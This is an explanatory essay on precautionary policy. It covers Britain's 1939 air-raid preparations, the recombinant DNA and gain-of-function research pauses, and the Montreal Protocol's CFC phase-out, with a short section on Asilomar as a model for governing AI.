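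Owning a gas mask did not commit anyone to using it. But nobody could recover the money or research effort spent on the masks, and the government had declined to fund comparable research on high explosive and incendiary bombs, which did fall. The masks may have helped to deter a gas attack, since the Germans presumably knew that Britain had them, but we cannot tell from the absence of gas attacks whether they did.

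Evacuation required much more of people. An early plan, completed in 1934, proposed moving 3.5 million people out of inner London at an estimated cost to the government of about £920,000 a week. The later scheme covered several large cities but only certain groups: schoolchildren with their teachers, younger children with their mothers, expectant mothers, and some blind and disabled adults. Participation was voluntary, so planners could only assume how many would take part. They settled on 80 per cent of those eligible and arranged transport for about 4 million people, most of whom would stay in private houses.

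The order to evacuate reached London County Council at 11.07 a.m. on 31 August 1939, and the evacuation began the next morning, two days before Britain declared war. About 1.5 million people left. No bombers came, and families began to go home. By 8 January 1940, according to figures the Minister of Health gave Parliament (Hansard, 1940), 43 per cent of the unaccompanied children had returned, along with 86 per cent of the children who had travelled with their mothers and 88 per cent of the mothers. The History of Government blog's *Child evacuees in the Second World War* (2019) puts the total number who returned at around 900,000. Most of the mothers and small children were therefore back in the target areas eight months before the Blitz.

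An evacuated family could return home for the price of a train ticket, but education officials had assumed that schools in the evacuation areas would stay shut throughout the war, and had decided that these schools needed no air raid shelters. Civil defence services, the army and others had then taken over all or part of some 2,000 schools in the evacuation areas and in the "neutral" areas, which neither sent nor received evacuees. The reception areas were short of the services that might have persuaded people to stay. The Ministry of Health had asked for £405,000 to prepare hostels, maternity homes and other facilities there, of which the Treasury had approved £22,500 by 17 August, according to Titmuss.

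In spring 1940 the government made a new evacuation plan for 670,000 schoolchildren. Unlike the first, it would start only when heavy raids began. Few parents registered their children after seeing how the first evacuation went. But evacuation revived once the bombing began, and in February 1941 about 1.34 million evacuees of all kinds were living in billets in England and Wales.

### Emptied hospitals and dark streets

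Clearing the hospitals caused the most serious harm. The Ministry of Health had hoped to free about 100,000 beds for air raid casualties by discharging patients. Hospitals applied the instructions so strictly that they sent home about 140,000 people, most of them within two days. They included 7,000 or 8,000 people with tuberculosis, some of whom returned to crowded homes with young children. One hospital almoner, the equivalent of a social worker, recorded that patients with early, operable cancer had gone home untreated. Titmuss calculated that hospitals treated about 40 per cent fewer air raid casualties over the whole war than the number of patients they had discharged in those two days.

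Readmitting a patient could not undo the spread of a cancer or the infection of a child. Readmission was also slow, partly because the government was paying the voluntary hospitals £100,000 a week for beds they were supposed to keep empty. These hospitals were charities, often in debt, and would lose income if they reopened their wards. Doctors and equipment had also moved out of the city centres.

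The condition of the civilian sick led the government to change the policy, even though it still believed that the risk of bombing was as great as before. By May 1940 it had released more than 1,000 institutions, with about 85,000 beds, from the emergency scheme, partly because many were unsuitable for casualties. It had also been adding beds. In November 1939, according to Hansard (1939), the hospitals in the scheme that sent in returns had 170,000 vacant beds, of which the government had supplied 110,000. The added beds gave it a large reserve that did not depend on sending patients home.

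The blackout began at sunset on 1 September 1939, and Britons could not leave their windows uncovered and their streets fully lit again for nearly six years. The government could have lifted it on any evening, but it could not undo the accidents that had already happened. Road deaths rose in the first months of the blackout. Titmuss found that from 1940 to 1943 the road death rate fell considerably among adults, while more children died. He attributed the children's deaths to disruptions other than the blackout, such as lost schooling and mothers at work.

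His clearest evidence about the blackout is that accidental deaths among old people began to rise in 1939, before the bombing, which suggests that the darkness was the cause. Between 1939 and 1941, over 2,300 more people above the age of 65 died from falls than would have died at the pre-war rate, although the raids also contributed once they began. Until then, the blackout did this harm without any visible benefit. The number of lives it saved is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how well German crews would have aimed at lit towns.

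### Ration books without a starting date

Officials prepared food rationing years ahead as a standby measure. The British Geriatrics Society's *As We Once Were* reports that less than a third of the food available in Britain at the start of the war was home-produced, and dates the planning of rationing to 1936. The government set up its Food (Defence Plans) Department that year, and ration books were in print by 1938.

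The department announced its plans in April 1939. A new Ministry of Food would be the only importer of food and the only buyer of what British farms and factories produced, working through 19 regional offices and 1,400 local committees. The Post's *Food in Wartime*, a dispatch to New Zealand from its London correspondent, reported that sixty million ration cards were ready. A United Press Association cable said that a set of telegrams would put the entire system into operation, and listed the foods the government meant to ration: bacon, meat, condensed milk, butter, margarine, cooking fats and sugar.

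Titmuss noted that the machinery for rationing was ready at the end of August 1939, but the Cabinet had not decided which foods to ration or how soon after the outbreak of war to begin. The public and officials expected rationing to start at once, but it started on 8 January 1940, 127 days after the declaration of war. TRMT's *Feeding the nation in wartime*, a local museum's account, describes considerable opposition to rationing in Parliament and the press, and says that Winston Churchill, who had just rejoined the Cabinet, thought it "defeatist".

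Ministers may also have delayed rationing because waiting seemed less dangerous than it had with evacuation. The forecast implied 10,000 deaths a day from the moment the bombers arrived, so ministers who waited to see whether it was right might have waited too long. Food stocks, by contrast, run down gradually. The April cable reported that the country could carry on for three months under the temporary food plan, and ministers saw no immediate harm in postponing rationing, whereas imposing it would annoy every household. The preparations also made delay less dangerous, because the ministry could begin rationing soon after the Cabinet agreed. The loss from waiting was whatever extra butter, bacon and sugar people ate in the meantime.

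Advance preparation let the ministry start with a few foods and add others later. The first weekly ration was four ounces of bacon or ham, four of butter and twelve of sugar, according to *The Kitchen Front*, an account of wartime housekeeping. Meat followed in March 1940, tea, margarine and cooking fat in July, and cheese in May 1941, according to the Ministry of Food's booklet *Rationing in the United Kingdom*. Many women remembered the long queues of the First World War and the ration coupons that shops could not honour, and they dreaded a repeat. *The Kitchen Front* calls the new system an immense success, but it had no fixed end date, and the last controls, on meat, lasted until July 1954.

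### A bad forecast and useful preparations

The events of 1939 can easily be read as a false alarm that hurt people. The forecast of bombing casualties relied on a multiplier from a few old raids, which committees passed on to one another until nobody remembered how weak it was. Titmuss criticised the government for commissioning no research into how bombing would affect civilian life, and he listed the uncritical use of historical evidence among the reasons the forecast failed. He also thought it uncomfortably easy to blame the planners in hindsight, since it was their duty to consider the worst that might happen.

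The other reading is based on how the preparations were later used. The emergency hospital scheme treated few civilians in its first months, but within eight months it had admitted some 82,000 sick soldiers, and in the spring of 1940 it took in about 32,000 sick and wounded British soldiers from the Continent. It also left many hospitals with better equipment and specialised centres for fractures, burns and head injuries. By August 1939 the authorities had distributed a million steel shelters and enrolled nearly 1.5 million people in civil defence. Both were in place when the bombers came, a year later than the planners had expected and mostly by night instead of by day.

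The second reading is stronger for preparations that would be useful whatever form the attack took. Shelters, extra beds, trained staff and printed ration books were worth having in case they were needed, and keeping them ready harmed few people. The first reading fits measures the government put into effect at once because it expected bombs within hours. Discharging hospital patients in September 1939 would have done the same harm even if the casualty estimate had been exactly right, because the raids were still a year away.

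A better multiplier might not have spared those patients either. The Ministry of Health had calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million beds. At 15 casualties per ton instead of 50, the lowest figure would still have been 300,000. The scheme had about 195,000 beds ready in September 1939, so officials would still have looked for more. They had not accounted for the harm done by emptying a bed, and they learned of it within weeks. When they needed more capacity in the summer of 1940, they agreed not to expel patients en masse again. Instead, they planned to take over boarding schools and hotels in an emergency such as an invasion. This would provide another 60,000 to 70,000 beds, and they stored basic equipment for the buildings they meant to use first.

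## Pauses on biological research: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function

Biologists can decline to do experiments they fear, whereas British planners could not stop Germany from building bombers. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. That pause lasted seven months. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function studies, in which researchers alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. That pause lasted more than three years. A broader one began in May 2025 and was still in force in late November 2026.

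### What the Berg letter asked for

By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists at a conference that summer worried about where the new DNA might end up and asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off his own experiment with a monkey tumour virus after colleagues objected.

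Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. They also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

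The letter's eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on potential risks, since hardly any data existed, and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments. They asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or until there were adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. At the end of the letter they asked for less, a delay until "attempts have been made" to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution" of the open questions. Nobody could have measured whether either condition had been met, but the proposed meeting set a date by which people would have to decide whether to continue the pause.

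No law backed the request, and many scientists protested. Everyone still observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* found only one precedent, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that might help Germany.

### How Asilomar ended the pause

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists knew little more about the hazards than the signatories had known the previous July. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. They listed basic questions that nobody could yet answer, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive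 in the outside world and whether added DNA helps or hinders them.

Work resumed anyway because the participants thought they could meet the other condition and keep the molecules contained. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. Minimal-risk work required only the ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing a coat and not eating at the bench. High-risk work required air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of the exhaust air. The participants also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected these strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, although other researchers were still developing them.

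The participants agreed that protection should be strictest at first, and that later experience might raise or lower the level required for an experiment. They kept some experiments off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and with toxin genes. The pause had therefore produced a plan for working under uncertainty but very little evidence about the hazards. If Berg and colleagues had made a better evaluation of the hazards the only condition for ending the pause, scientists would have had to wait for years.

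### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge moratorium

In June 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar principles into conditions on its grants. Its guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, which were based on how poorly the host bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. Experiments with riskier DNA required stricter containment, and NIH prohibited some experiments outright, including any deliberate release into the environment. Some permitted experiments could not start until NIH approved a sufficiently weakened strain of *E. coli* in late 1976, by which time the researchers who wanted to do them had been waiting more than two years.

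Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory alarmed the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, that summer. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings at which local biologists argued on both sides. In July 1976 the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on work at levels P3 and P4, and the city set up a review board of residents, most of them not scientists. The board needed more time, so the city extended the moratorium. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and in February the council made the recommendations a city ordinance.

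The Cambridge moratorium lasted about seven months, as the Berg pause had. That was more than twice its planned length, but it ended because the city had assigned a group to answer a specific question. The moratorium also drove some work away. Tom Maniatis, a Harvard molecular biologist who needed P3 facilities, moved his research elsewhere and then took a post at the California Institute of Technology.

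### The evidence that loosened the rules

Most of the reassuring evidence came after work had resumed. Researchers fed volunteers *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, and found that it did not establish itself in the gut. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserted DNA could not turn K-12 into the cause of an epidemic. Some attendees pointed out that this left open whether the DNA could pass from K-12 to hardier bacteria.

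Also in 1977, biologists discovered that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria cannot remove these interruptions, so a bacterium that picked up a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to make a working animal protein than people had feared. NIH scientists then tested the danger more directly, using a virus that causes tumours in mice. They reported in 1979 that its DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus was on its own. The Berg letter had called for this kind of experiment almost five years earlier.

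Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, decided how far to loosen the rules after public hearings and with advice from a committee of mostly scientists. His superior Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, approved the first major revision in December 1978 and added more nonscientists to the committee. The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some classes of experiments, and NIH loosened the rules further over the next few years. In 1977 Congress had considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none, so NIH could change the rules without new legislation.

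The rules delayed some valuable work and redirected other work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, because the work required P4 containment. Genentech used chemically synthesised genes, which faced lighter rules, and got bacteria to make human insulin that year. Researchers also complied less fully than they had during the pause. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it.

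Nearly 50 years later, the guidelines are still in force in amended form. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy to replace them. The policy would extend oversight to all research with biohazards, whether or not it involves altered genes, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

As with the small trial in the earlier example, regulators let the work proceed under restrictions that limited the damage if something went wrong, and they relaxed the restrictions as results came in. A weakened gut bacterium suited this approach reasonably well because it was unlikely to survive outside the lab.

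### The weapons programme that the pause did not reach

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders secretly set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to apply the new molecular biology to the weapons the convention banned. Biopreparat came to employ tens of thousands of people. One of its aims was to make antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax, which is close to the first type of experiment that Berg and colleagues had asked everyone to defer.

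Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference, but the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet programme was already under way when the pause began, so the pause did not cause it, and seven months was too short to give Soviet scientists much of a lead. The episode still shows a weakness of voluntary restraint. The scientists at Asilomar could not have weighed the chance that a rival would go ahead, because they did not know they had one. Peer pressure works on scientists who publish their results, and the Soviet weapons scientists did not publish theirs.

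### The funding pause of 2014

In 2011 two research groups, one Dutch and one American, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. In January 2012, as news of the work spread, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

Supporters of such studies argue that altering a virus is sometimes the only way to find out what its genes do, and that the results help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a laboratory doing this kind of work had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch study, replied in 2015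 that such an accident should happen less than once in 33 billion years, a rate more than a million times lower than their lowest estimate.

In the summer of 2014, mistakes at federal laboratories, including the possible exposure of dozens of government staff to anthrax, made accidents seem more likely. On 17 October the White House paused funding for new gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered work that made these viruses more harmful or helped them spread among mammals in respiratory droplets, according to the NIH statement reprinted in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. Newsday reported that studies of natural strains could mostly continue. The White House also asked researchers already doing gain-of-function work on these viruses to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it.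 Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the American ferret study, told Greenfieldboyce (2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about those under way.

The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH stopped 21 projects at first and later let 10 of them proceed, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS projects were meant to give scientists a way to test drugs and vaccines in animals. The first version of the pause was probably too broad, and its exemptions probably worked as intended, since nearly half the stopped projects went ahead.

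Officials also had to decide which projects the pause covered. In 2016 NIH allowed EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to continue a coronavirus project with the Wuhan Institute of Virology because it judged that the planned experiments fell outside the pause. That decision became politically controversial after the Covid-19 pandemic began in Wuhan. NIH later said that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the virus that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

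### What the review found, and how the pause ended

The 2014 pause had no end date. NIH promised to keep to it until the government had finished a review that included the National Research Council and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. The advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began. It concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight, and that some of it should not go ahead.

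NIH had also hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. The firm could compare some experiments with others, but it had too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate confidently how likely any of them was to cause a pandemic. The review helped officials decide which studies deserved the most scrutiny, but it did not settle the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier. The missing accident data had to come from better reporting by laboratories, and a longer pause on the experiments would not have supplied it.

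The government then took another 19 months, half the length of the pause, to act on the outside experts' advice. It took this long because lifting the pause also depended on officials agreeing on a replacement, and they had no deadline for doing so. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department began reviewing proposals case by case before funding work likely to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Officials sent only a handful of projects through this review over the next several years, and critics complained that it was too secretive.

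The safeguards that ended the 1974 pause were also less suited to the disputed flu studies. Researchers could weaken the *E. coli* that carried recombinant DNA without spoiling most experiments. But the flu researchers were often studying the virus's ability to spread, so they could not remove that ability without spoiling the experiment, and a single laboratory escape could in principle cause the full damage.

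### A new suspension with a later exit

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that combined several sets of rules and covered more pathogens. It was to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that the order superseded NIH's version of the 2024 policy and that it would no longer accept proposals for the covered work. In June, NIH (2025) ended support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

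Some supporters of tighter rules cautiously welcomed the order. Lipsitch was among them, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, although other experts warned that its vague wording could stop low-risk studies with large benefits. They had reason to worry, since Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, reported that NIH had already suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and had flagged another 172 for possible suspension.

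Treatment Action Group argues that most of the tuberculosis projects used standard techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs and evades the immune system. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that a senior NIH official had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers considered safe. The group campaigns for this research, so it is not neutral, but the American Society for Microbiology also protested that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostics. The 2025 order could reach almost any pathogen because it defined the danger by the outcome of an experiment, whereas the 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus.

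The order tied the suspension to the new policy, which was due within 120 days, by early September 2025. Reason (2025) reported later that month that the deadline had passed without a policy. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, but it keeps the suspension in force until funding agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up a review board. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that work the agency had already flagged would stay paused.

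The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, still described the flagged projects as paused. It included an NIH notice from 16 November on another subject, but no NIH guidance on gain-of-function research. By then, some researchers had waited about 17 months to learn whether their projects could continue.

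The 2026 policy also turns part of the pause into a ban. Agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. If an experiment only has the potential for such an outcome, meaning a likelihood that relevant experts would consider more than trivial, the new board must first confirm that it is not in the prohibited category. An experiment can therefore be reviewed or banned depending on whether people call a small probability "substantial", which is the same threshold problem that arises in the debate over precaution. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

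In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy's purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's Allen Segal said that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease.

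The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. The instructions for these reviews cover new risks and implementation problems, but not evidence that a risk was smaller than officials had feared. The participants at Asilomar had expected to revise their assessments of risk both up and down. Officials could still loosen the new ban, but someone would have to argue for the change, and researchers without federal money for the prohibited experiments will find it harder to produce the evidence.

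### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have often looked to Asilomar as a precedent. In January 2017 many of them met at the same conference centre and drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, and the 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause cited gain-of-function research as something society had paused before. People who favour the comparison point out that rival scientists in several countries stopped promising work at their peers' request, before any law required it, and that NIH began with strict rules and relaxed them within three years.

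Critics reply that the conditions were unusually favourable. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. In a 25-year retrospective, The Scientist described the Asilomar attendees as an elite group. Little money was at stake, since Genentech did not exist until 1976, and a seven-month delay slowed a typical laboratory's work and perhaps lost it a first publication. Frontier AI companies have far more to lose by stopping, and their investors expect them to compete. Berg later warned that scientists and the public should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field.

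The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut object that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem narrowly, as accidents that better containment could prevent, and then presented themselves as the ones to solve it. The scientists left out deliberate misuse and wider questions about who should control the technology. A meeting on AI with the same agenda would omit the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons, which are among the main reasons people give for restricting it.

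The critics have the better case about voluntary pauses. Researchers complied fully when the request was brief and covered few experiments. By 1978, when there was money to be made from human insulin, researchers were moving to other countries or changing their methods to avoid the strictest requirements, although they mostly stayed within the rules. AI development resembles that later period more than it resembles the months before Asilomar.

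The supporters have a stronger case about what came after the pause. Graded containment let research continue while regulators learned, and it did not require everyone to agree about the danger. NIH could impose it because the scientists needed grants. The federal gain-of-function rules have also relied on research funding, and the 2026 policy only encourages institutions that take no federal research money to follow similar procedures. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a government that wanted graded rules for it would need legislation or control over something else the companies need.

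## Cutting CFCs on a schedule that could be revised

While NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA over time, governments tightened theirs on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production by half and arranged for scientists to report regularly on whether that was enough. Within five years, they had agreed to phase out CFCs.

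CFCs are too stable to break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), loses it to a stray oxygen atom, and is then free to start again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules in this way, and ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974. Their paper, *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, estimated that the gases would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years.

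Because of those lifetimes, a delay in cutting emissions would raise concentrations for decades. Suppose that a gas lasts 100 years on average and that the atmosphere already holds 15 years' worth of current emissions. Each year, sunlight then destroys an amount equal to only 15 per cent of annual emissions, so the concentration keeps rising until emissions fall by 85 per cent. Analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached about the same figure for CFCs in 1986. Even if all emissions stopped at once, about three-quarters of the gas already in the air would still be there 30 years later.

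### Ten years of moving estimates

Scientists agreed early on that CFCs could destroy ozone, but their estimates of the loss kept changing. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), Molina and Rowland predicted a loss of 7 to 13 per cent over a century. The US National Academy of Sciences then published a series of estimates of the eventual loss if the world kept using CFCs. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the academy had more than doubled its first estimate within three years, and that a British government report described such figures as of doubtful significance.

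| Year | Estimated ozone loss |
|---|---|
| 1974 (Molina and Rowland) | 7–13% over 100 years |
| 1976 (National Academy of Sciences) | 7.5% eventually |
| 1979 (National Academy of Sciences) | 16.5% eventually, half of it within 30 years |
| 1982 (National Academy of Sciences) | 5–9% eventually |
| 1984 (National Academy of Sciences) | 2–4% eventually |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring the rates of the relevant reactions. By 1984 modellers were also accounting for other gases, such as methane and carbon dioxide, that tend to raise ozone levels. According to Reason, the academy then thought total ozone might even increase.

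The changes greatly altered the expected harm. The Los Angeles Times (1986) cited an academy prediction that every 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. If cases rise in proportion to ozone loss, the lowest 1984 estimate of the loss implied 24,000 extra cases, and the 1979 estimate implied up to 495,000.

The models in these reports all included only reactions between gases and left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which turned out to cause the worst losses. Scientists had therefore not ruled out losses much larger than the estimates. But because the estimates had fallen to 2–4 per cent, an official reading the reports in order could reasonably have concluded that the threat was fading.

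### The aerosol ban of 1978

In March 1978, US federal regulators banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans, exempting uses they considered essential. The academy's latest estimate was then 7.5 per cent, and the estimates were still changing. Reason, a libertarian magazine, attributes the ban to a campaign by environmentalists. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar restrictions around the same time.

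Aerosols were an easy place to start. They accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could replace the gas with cheap hydrocarbons such as butane, or sell products such as deodorant in a pump or a stick. Many shoppers had already stopped buying the sprays. If the threat had turned out to be a false alarm, the country would have lost very little from restricting them.

The ban left refrigeration, car air conditioning, foam and solvents untouched. In 1980 the EPA suggested capping these uses, but it dropped the idea as the estimates of ozone loss fell and a new administration hostile to regulation took office. Around the same time, DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, wound down its search for substitutes. By the mid-1980s world production was growing again.

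### What the negotiators knew

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same losses, but its software had marked such low readings as suspect. None of the forecasts had predicted anything like this "ozone hole".

Scientists did not yet know what caused the ozone hole. Some blamed CFCs, while others proposed changes in the wind or in the sun's activity. An expedition in 1986 found unusual chlorine compounds above Antarctica, which supported the CFC explanation but did not prove it. Diplomats were negotiating a treaty at the time, and they largely set the hole aside because its cause was in dispute, although it had made politicians and the public more worried.

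Governments signed the treaty on 16 September 1987. On the same day a NASA research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the Antarctic ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide rising steeply just where ozone fell. NASA announced the expedition's first results two weeks later. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were probably part of the reason.

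The treaty was therefore precautionary when governments signed it, though people often remember it as a response to the ozone hole. Its preamble calls the controls "precautionary measures". The negotiators had more than a forecast to go on. They knew that the gases were accumulating, understood the basic chemistry, and could see a large unexplained loss of ozone. *Model Predictions*, a chapter of a 1985 international assessment, noted that modellers had also studied high-flying aircraft and fertilisers as threats to ozone, but that two CFCs had remained among the main concerns.

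### A half cut that was hard to cancel

The treaty came into force on 1 January 1989. It froze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then required cuts to 20 per cent below those levels from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below them from mid-1998. A separate freeze covered halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

The 50 per cent cut was designed to be hard to cancel. Under the original text (FCDO, 1990), it would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voting decided otherwise, and those members had to account for at least two-thirds of total consumption. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place, and a manufacturer that wanted it cancelled would have had to win over most of the world's large users.

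Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years. The delay might have tempted them to expand production first to raise their baseline. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* limited that temptation by setting the production baseline at the average for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

Members also agreed to stop importing CFCs and products containing them, such as refrigerators, from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting CFCs to those countries. A country that stayed out to profit from unrestricted production would have lost most of its customers, and would have lost more as other countries joined. These trade bans address the problem of a rival that carries on while others pause, by making it less profitable to do so. The treaty could take effect only after ratification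 by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so no small group would have had to bear the restrictions alone.

### How the allowances worked

The treaty limited production according to the damage it could do to the ozone layer. Officials multiplied the tonnage of each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, which is its effect relative to that of the same weight of CFC-11, and added up the results. CFC-11 counts as 1 and CFC-113, a solvent, as 0.8. A country that made 100 tonnes of each in 1986 had a baseline of 180, so the 50 per cent cut reduced its limit to 90. It could then make 90 tonnes of CFC-11, 112.5 tonnes of CFC-113, or a mixture, depending on which was harder to do without.

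The United States divided its national total among the companies that had made or imported the gases in 1986. Each company received allowances in proportion to its past business and could sell them. The consolidated *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018) also lets one country transfer part of its production limit to another, as long as their combined output stays within their combined limits. An efficient factory could then stay open while a less efficient one closed.

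To ration CFCs, a government only had to monitor a few factories and ports, whereas British food rationing had needed a ration book for every person. As the allowances shrank, CFCs became more expensive, and the users who could most easily switch to alternatives gave them up first. The shortage could also enrich the producers, who had received their allowances for free. Congress took back some of that windfall through a tax on CFCs that started at $1.37 a pound in 1990.

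### Revising the schedule

If the EPA was right that stopping CFCs from accumulating required a cut of about 85 per cent, the treaty's 50 per cent cut would not have been enough. The treaty addressed this by requiring expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the alternatives in 1990 and at least every four years after that.

Members can change the schedule through what the treaty calls an adjustment. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, the treaty's secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. Members must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort, in which case the change needs a two-thirds majority. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

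Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The members adopted both an adjustment and an amendment in London in June 1990. The adjustment took effect about eight months later, but the amendment didn't take effect until August 1992. According to the United Nations handbook on the treaty, 65 countries had ratified the amendment by the end of July 1993.

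| Version | Cuts in CFCs from 1986 levels, for richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

The London text, as reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission, allowed countries 150 per cent of their 1986 level from July 1991 to December 1992. This did not loosen the yearly limit, because the period lasted 18 months. The only purpose was to move the accounts to calendar years.

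The London amendment added other chlorine compounds, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. It also set up a fund through which richer countries pay poorer ones to convert their factories, and this helped persuade China and India to join. In Copenhagen the members added the pesticide methyl bromide and the HCFCs, which were replacing CFCs but still did some damage to ozone.

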